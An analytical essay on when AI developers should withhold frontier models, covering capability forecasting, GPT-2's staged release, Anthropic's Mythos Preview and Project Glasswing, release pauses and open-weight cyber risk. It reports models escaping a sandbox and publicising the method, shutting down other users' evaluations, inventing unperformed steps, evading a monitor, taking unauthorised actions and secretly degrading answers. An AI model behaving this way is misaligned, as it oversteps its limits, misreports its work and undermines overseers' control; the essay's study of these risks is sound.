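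But the calculation depends on assumptions about the attacker. In the ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds overall in only 0.1% of attempts. Suppose the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to three times. The chance of completing each step then rises to 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 26%. The attacker is about 270 times more likely to succeed, even though the model and its score per step are the same.

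A smooth average can also conceal the step that matters most. Suppose a model gets nine of the steps right 95% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is

0.95^9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.6%.

If the next model raises the tenth step to 50%, the chance becomes 32%. The average success rate per step rises only from 86% to 91%, which looks like ordinary progress. To anticipate the danger, the developer would have to know which step was holding attackers back and test it separately. But its list of required skills may be wrong, and it may be unable to test the hardest step safely.

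### Predicting an ability before it appears

Once models do better than chance at a task, forecasting becomes much easier. Snell and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI predicted a model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. In their own work, they tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that didn't yet have it, which is harder.

The researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a task made its performance rise above chance earlier in pre-training, and that more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. They therefore fine-tuned many versions of a small model on different amounts of data and fitted a curve showing how the point moved. They then extended the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

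The researchers fitted the curve to versions of a three-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions on models with seven and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, they could predict the jump using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for a test of school mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the method also works when some of that growth comes from better training techniques, these results correspond to 3.3 to 7.6 months' warning. Even the 4.3-fold gap on MMLU is smaller than Anthropic's former sixfold safety margin.

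This work comes closest to what a developer needs because it concerns abilities that the tested models don't have. It also predicts the point at which a model first beats chance, which may come well before an ability is dangerous and would give the developer extra time. But the four tests were easy by the standards of 2026. The researchers also estimated that a Llama 2 model from Meta would need about 325 billion parameters to beat chance on a harder programming test. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

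Fine-tuning may help less with tasks that require a model to combine many skills over a long period, as a cyberattack does. The method also requires training examples of the task, and a developer should not collect good examples of a complete biological attack. It could be more useful for separate steps, such as finding an error in a laboratory procedure. A developer that plans to release weights should already be fine-tuning its models on such steps to test what an attacker could achieve. It could fit the same kind of curve with little extra work by saving the results from weaker models and smaller amounts of data.

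#### Rare behaviour in an existing model

A model can also seem to become dangerous suddenly when many more people start using it. Suppose one request in 100,000 produces a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but after a million requests at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such cases. For each request in a test set, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. They used the ten riskiest requests to calculate how quickly the highest probability should grow as the number of requests increased. In their misuse tests, another model wrote requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

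When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to show that a rare failure needs attention, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true risk from 0.1% to 10%. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a provider to launch a model with too few safeguards.

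These forecasts are more useful for hosted access than for open weights, because a provider can estimate how many requests it will receive and update the forecast as they arrive. But Jones and colleagues assumed that people would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. With open weights, an attacker can also fine-tune the model, so the old measurements no longer apply. Above all, every forecast estimated how often an existing model would reveal something dangerous, and the method cannot predict what a more capable model could reveal.

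#### An early sign inside the model

Researchers can sometimes see an ability forming inside a model before it affects the output. The best-studied example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. When a first name reappears, for instance, the mechanism helps the model predict the surname that followed it before. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an earlier study of 34 models, which found that all those with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. A simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token forms first.

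In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and used the simpler mechanism as a warning sign. It appeared a median of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the model learned to copy patterns. A rule based on the model's falling prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

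Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a different artificial language. Ten out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small. A rule that was right only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row.

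Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented the copying ability from developing. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time. The fixed interval stopped holding when Howe changed the training settings, because training took longer or shorter overall. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. In a final test on five new runs, the ability always appeared within the range of 1.11 to 1.36 times that step.

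If the same proportions held in a 100-day training run, an alarm on day 84 would predict that the ability will appear between days 93 and 114. The developer could use the time in between to arrange tests or pause the run. But nobody knows an equivalent early mechanism for designing a pathogen or planning a cyberattack. A developer of leading models also can't train dozens of copies to calibrate an alarm, and can't easily measure false alarms, because that requires training versions that are unable to learn the dangerous ability. Howe acknowledges these obstacles. Of the three approaches, this one gives the most precise forecasts but is the furthest from practical use on a dangerous ability.

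### Jumps from better ways of using a model

A model can also improve sharply without further pre-training when people find a better way to prompt it, give it tools or fine-tune it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. They note that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and that recent gains in capability have increasingly come from methods applied after the initial training.

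Whether a technique helps can depend on the model's scale. Wei and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step worked better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions helped larger models but worsened the performance of those trained with less than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Other researchers soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design. A developer that tried a new technique on a small model to save money might therefore find it useless and not realize that it would help a large one.

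More frequent tests during training can catch a jump in capability that comes from scale, but not one caused by a technique invented a year later. The developer would have to retest its older models whenever an important new technique appeared, and for models whose weights were already published, the retest would come too late.

People may disagree about predictability partly because they are asking different questions. After an apparent jump in capability, researchers can often find a measure that had been improving smoothly beforehand. A developer has to choose the measure in advance, without knowing which technique or missing skill will matter.

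### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

Anthropic's recent decisions in biology show why it matters whether capabilities can be forecast. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons.

In November, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its August risk report, which listed the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misalignment.

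The wording of the higher threshold partly supports Mowshowitz's doubt. Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. A well-funded team that lacks only this expertise is much like the attacker who can complete nine steps but not the tenth. A modest gain in that expertise could help the team greatly but might hardly change a model's score on a general biology test.

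The risk of such a step change depends on how well a model already performs the other steps. If it completes each of the other nine half the time, raising the tenth from 1% to 50% gives an overall success rate of 0.1%. If it completes each of them 95% of the time, the same improvement gives 32%. Two models can therefore do equally badly on the hardest step while one is much closer to being dangerous, so a developer should record performance on the other steps even when the model fails the whole task.

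Anthropic has not published the weights of Mythos 5.2, so it can still respond if it has misjudged the model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply for access to Mythos, and the public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

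## Models withheld although no stated threshold required it

Developers have withheld models on judgement alone since at least 2019. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, although the company's policy had no threshold for cyberattack. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack.

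### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said the company was not sure it was right. OpenAI quoted the line in its charter saying that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, but did not name an ability or test result that had led to the decision. Much of its evidence consisted of sample texts. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects, and noted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under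 water.

OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest. It adopted what it called a staged release only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported, and then published larger versions as it learned more.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
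| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

In May, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others would replicate it, and what misuse had appeared. It did not say how it combined them. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the latest version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the full model. Outsiders could not tell how much malicious use it would take to change the plan.

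In a survey that influenced the final decision, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the August version. But the August version had gained more than three times as much over the May version, and OpenAI had already released it. A relative threshold that compares each version only with the last lets small increases in risk add up.

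OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and it is impossible to tell from the lack of known cases whether the delay prevented misuse.

Many researchers thought OpenAI had stopped too early. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

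Hugh Zhang made a more detailed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang therefore thought the public would be safer if more people saw what GPT-2 could do, and judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. An opposing article, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

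The critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself, and Altman later called the worry misplaced. But OpenAI's mistake delayed researchers' access to the full model by nine months, which is much less harmful than withholding it permanently. Zhang had also suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it thought a short delay was necessary. With a set date, OpenAI would have kept most of the benefit of caution, and researchers would have known how long they had to wait.

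### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as it judged the model ready from tests run during training. This time it first held a 24-hour review, because it was concerned that a misaligned model could damage the company's systems.

During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could run it in the tools that let models act on the company's computers. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks at once. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the model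 was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders approved wider use, and staff got access on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. In a later test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a restricted computer and message a researcher. The model did so and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave staff access.

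Anthropic gave three reasons for the failure: its automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, rare behaviour appears only across many such sessions, and the small test group tried fewer kinds of work than staff did later. Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it with more realistic tests. Its experience suggests that a quick review can justify keeping a model from staff for longer, but is weak evidence that wider access is safe.

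### The gains in hacking ability

Anthropic's standard security puzzles could no longer distinguish between its best models, so the company relied more on tests using real software. On CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known flaws in real programs, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them on the first attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. It improved far more at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 managed this only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview did it reliably, though in a version of the test without some of the browser's usual defences.

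According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

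Outside testers also found limits. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. But the testers capped the amount of text the model could use, and its results were still improving when it reached the cap.

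### Project Glasswing and the gap in the policy

On 7 April, six weeks after staff got access, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It offered hosted access, for cybersecurity only, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners' use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders need to study attacks. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted release a departure from how companies had released leading proprietary models.

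This was the early-access stage of a defender-first release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, patched or not, and announced that about 150 organisations were being added to the project.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, automated research and sabotage by misaligned models. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk in those areas to be low, and concluded that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy's thresholds and the results relevant to them therefore gave no reason to expect Anthropic to withhold the model.

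Anthropic had stated that its policy was "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wanted to focus on the catastrophic risks it considered most important. A company can test each item on a short list thoroughly, but a model that stays below every listed threshold may still be dangerous. The policy's omission of cyberattack was not evidence that models' cyberattack capabilities were safe.

Adding a cyber threshold might not have changed the outcome either. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's Critical level, but OpenAI may still release a model at that level, as it did with Astra. A similar rule would have made Anthropic explain why its safeguards for Mythos Preview were inadequate, which would have helped outsiders, but the company would still have had to judge when they became adequate.

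### Fable 5 and the separation of abilities

Anthropic would not release models as capable as Mythos Preview more broadly until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing.

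DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two were the same model with different safeguards. Filters called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 either refused it or passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. If the classifiers worked, people could use Anthropic's best model for ordinary programming but not for an attack. Anthropic could not have offered the two separately if it had released the model's weights.

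When users asked about building advanced AI, Fable 5 initially gave deliberately worse answers without telling them. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed the system so that users would know. Critics could object because Anthropic had described the practice in its system card. Slowing other people's AI research may reduce danger, but it also hinders Anthropic's competitors.

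In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three access tiers for security professionals and moved existing Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. For hosted models, the company now has several points at which it restricts access, depending on who the user is and what they want to do.

### A withdrawal ordered by the US government

In June 2026 the US government, rather than the developer, decided to withhold models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

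An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Two days before the withdrawal, Axios reported that Amodei had proposed letting the government block dangerous models after mandatory testing. The Commerce Department used a similar power before Congress had agreed on any such tests.

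The order worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later would have come too late.

### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause would last until the company improved its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had already delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

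Amodei gave no measurable condition for ending this pause, such as a date or a score that the classifiers must reach. The same day, he announced a separate delay to the training of Anthropic's next model. That delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So the end of each delay depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own work.

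A developer could set a measurable condition for resuming release, so that outsiders would know what it was waiting for. In the example of the twenty groups of attackers, hosted access stayed within the risk limit only if safeguards stopped at least 94.4% of the added attacks. If independent testers tried 1,000 realistic attacks and the classifiers stopped 950, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93.5%, so the developer would have to keep waiting. If the classifiers stopped 970, the lower end of the range would be almost 96%, and the developer could resume. It would need to repeat the test after release because attackers would still look for methods that the testers had missed.

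OpenAI also left its standard vague when it decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Judgement and stated rules

| Decision | Who made it | Basis | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Fear of deceptive text and spam | Nine months |
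| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Nine weeks until a public successor with filters |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export controls | 19 days |
| New frontier models, November 2026 | Anthropic | Inadequate misuse classifiers | No stated end |

Mythos Preview is the best argument for letting developers use their own judgement about when to withhold a model. Anthropic discovered a danger that its policy did not cover and acted on it within six weeks, without first having to write a new threshold. But a company that may withhold a model whenever it feels uneasy will sometimes withhold harmless ones. OpenAI also had no rule for the danger that led it to withhold GPT-2, and it acted on much weaker evidence.

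Outsiders can't predict when a company will withhold a model that no stated threshold requires it to withhold, so it is hard for them to prepare. OpenAI's written threshold gave them some notice of Astra. On 18 August, sixteen days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level, which was publicly defined. But written rules only partly solve this problem, because companies change them. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 in July.

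Judgement is also hard to check, though Anthropic found a partial solution for Mythos Preview. It could not publish flaws that attackers might still exploit, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The code does not reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text is unchanged, which can prove that Anthropic had described the flaw by April. This lets outsiders check part of the evidence for withholding the model, but it can't prove that withholding it was the right response. A developer could also publish hashes of the results of failed safeguard tests, then publish the results once it had fixed the weaknesses.

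Commercial pressure can push a company towards either releasing a model or withholding it. A company earns more from a model it can sell to everyone, and Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Withholding a model can also be good publicity. Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and some observers saw Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as a way to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the November announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading.

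The share price doesn't show that Anthropic paused for commercial reasons. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. But outsiders can't see how much revenue a delay costs or what the company would have done if the cost had been higher. A pause that investors reward is also weak evidence of how the company would act if investors punished it for pausing.

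These weaknesses matter more when a company relies on its judgement to release a model than when it does so to withhold one. A developer could therefore allow its staff to withhold a model that has passed no written threshold, but not to release one that its rules require it to withhold. Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos Preview under this arrangement. To avoid a repeat of GPT-2, whenever the developer withholds a model that no rule required it to withhold, it could set a review date by which it must either publish its evidence or release the model.

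## Whether any trigger would fire too late

A developer can define a clear threshold, test for it honestly and still learn the result too late. The argument that this would happen with any trigger has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities can arrive with little warning.
2. Assessing a model takes time.
3. Responding to the result takes more time.
4. A developer cannot take back some of what it has disclosed.

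If all four hold, a developer may disclose something it should have withheld before it discovers that it has passed the switch point. Whether this happens depends on how long each stage takes and what the developer has disclosed.

### When a trigger is in time

Let the margin be the distance between the trigger and the danger, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace. A jump is progress that arrives all at once, for instance between one model and the next, so that no test can catch it halfway. The pace is the number of months' worth of ordinary progress that models make in one calendar month. The trigger is in time if

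(margin − jump) ÷ pace > test interval + test duration + response time.

The left side is the calendar time between passing the trigger and reaching the danger. The right side is the longest the developer could take to act, which is how long it would take if a model passed the trigger just after a test. It includes the interval between tests because developers can't run evaluations constantly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes this point about evaluations.

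Suppose the margin is six months' progress and there is no jump. The developer tests every three months, and testing and responding take a month each. At the ordinary pace, the developer has six months and needs five, so the response is finished one month before the margin runs out. If the pace doubles, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, the six months of progress take only three, and the response is two months late. The developer would then need a margin of more than ten months' progress, or would have to cut the whole process to less than three months.

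This calculation assumes that a test always detects a model that has passed the trigger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model tests that sometimes miss. They order tests by how severe a danger each can reveal, and give each part of that scale a sensitivity r, the rate at which the tests there detect what a model can do. If r is constant, the chance of having noticed a model that is a distance d past the trigger is

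1 − e^(−rd).

If r is 0.5 per month of progress, the chance that someone has noticed the model passing the trigger is 39% after one month of progress and 78% after three. On average, the model gets two months past the trigger before anyone notices. That cuts the six-month margin to four, so the trigger that had a month to spare would be a month late even at the ordinary pace.

Bova and his co-authors recommend that developers divide their effort between tests close to what current models can do, which track ordinary progress, and much harder tests. If a model passes the trigger unnoticed, the harder tests give the developer further chances to detect it, which limits how far past the trigger the model can get undetected.

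### Models that nobody has released

A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't need to know how often abilities appear suddenly, which researchers dispute. The inequality concerns the time until a model becomes dangerous, but the developer decides on release after training. Even if a model gains a year's worth of progress overnight, its developer can still withhold it. The developer also sets the release date, so it can test for as long as necessary, and withholding a model takes no preparation.

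For a first release, the developer needs only a good enough test that finishes before the release date. This is a strong objection to the claim that any trigger would fire too late. The objection holds for open weights as well as hosted access, provided the developer has tested what users could do with the weights.

But an unreleased model can do harm inside the company or during a test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. In July 2026, several OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic said the model still believed it was in a simulation even after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

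The inequality does apply to internal use, because a model may become dangerous while staff are running it. Automated safeguards can cut the response time from weeks to minutes, but only for behaviour they detect. OpenAI brought in monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

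### Methods and weights that are already public

A developer that discovers a danger in its newest model can withhold that model, but it can't recall the papers and weights it has already published, so a trigger that fires too late is a much more serious problem for those.

For methods, the developer has to add another delay to the right side of the inequality. Bostrom argued for early openness on the grounds that a method published long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then anyway. The developer therefore has to stop publishing a method at least as long before the dangerous stage as others would need to discover it. If they would need twelve months, the right side rises from five months to seventeen. A six-month margin is then eleven months too small, even at the ordinary pace.

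A developer that releases weights has to subtract from the margin any improvements that users make later. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how large these can be. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), like the UK institute, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Z.ai then built GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym. Opus 4.6 had scored 67% on the same test, and Mythos Preview 83%.

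So within about two months, further training enabled a model that anyone could download to match, on this test, one that Anthropic had refused to release generally. Z.ai had advantages that most attackers lack, including its own engineers and controlled environments where the model could practise hacking. But a well-funded group could have attempted the same training with the published weights, and tests of GLM-5.2 as released would not have measured the retrained model's abilities.

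Anthropic tried to allow for this kind of improvement in its policy. The policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, included headroom in case someone fine-tuned a model through Anthropic's own products or stole it "in the months following testing". Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate. A few months' headroom may be enough for a hosted model that the company will soon replace, but people can keep improving published weights for years.

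The permanence of a disclosure matters less if the danger fades. Once defenders have patched the software flaws that a model can find, its weights are less useful to attackers, and defenders may have stronger models by then. This argument is good for software but weaker for biological weapons, because defences against them may take many years to build.

Hosted access is much easier to correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' providers can block such prompts once they know about them.

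### How long assessment and response take

One month for testing is more than outside testers often get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers usually have days rather than weeks. The UK institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the industry, the time allowed before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

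Evaluators with more time can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty tests and repeat those with unclear results. This helps them avoid missing a danger or reporting one that isn't there. Without access before release, they have to test the public product, whose safeguards may conceal what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up company staff time and may interfere with release schedules. A developer that sets the launch date first and gives evaluators whatever days remain therefore causes much of the scheduling conflict itself.

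Trials with people take far longer. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, and its results did not appear until 2026. If assessment takes six months instead of one, the right side of the inequality rises to ten months, and the six-month margin is four months too short at the ordinary pace. Vaccaro and colleagues note that leading models now advance from week to week, so a developer that repeated a full trial at every stage would never finish testing.

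Even a quick test can give an out-of-date result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some comparisons had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber capability. The April version was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so testing the April version might not have revealed the difference either. A developer should therefore repeat its most important tests on the exact version it plans to release.

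An earlier trigger might not have changed the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai knew beforehand that the model was good at hacking, delayed the weights for safety testing, and then published them anyway. Outsiders may learn the details of such a danger only after release, as they did here. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, later found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. On 29 October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

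The response can also be slow, even though withholding a model is quick. After the incidents in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. People outside the company need longer. In August, security researchers found one of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The fix came out on 21 October, seven to twelve weeks later. If the response in the example took ten weeks instead of one month, the developer would need more than six months in total, and its trigger would fire slightly too late at the ordinary pace.

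### The software flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws were part of a wave of serious vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. GLM-5.3's weights were already public by then. If open models had caused the wave, that would be evidence that developers had stopped publishing weights too late.

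Researchers found the best-known flaws with closed models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Google's security company Wiz later found both flaws independently, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) recounts that a 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws, but the PHP Foundation had set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. News of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready, and attackers were already using them by the time it came out.

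There is less information about the other prominent case, which involves GitLab, the software that companies use to store and manage their code. One researcher reported four serious flaws in a month, the last of which affects versions going back to 2014. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) names no AI model and mentions no known attacks using that flaw as of 22 October. The researcher may have used an AI model, open or closed, but there is no evidence either way.

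Open models may have contributed more to attacks than to the discovery of flaws. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that a Chinese-linked espionage group used AI agents, running mostly on DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike, the security company that discovered the campaign, confirmed that the attackers broke into nine organisations and acted inside their systems. The techniques were familiar. In the attack on one Greek government body, a person gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 export of the organisation's mail directory.

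DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells hosted access. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", so it is unclear whether the group ran the model itself or used the company's service. If it used the service, DeepSeek could have cut off the group's access, and withholding the weights would have made no difference.

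The clearest evidence about open weights comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, in which Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws, then built a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer. This worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. It cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

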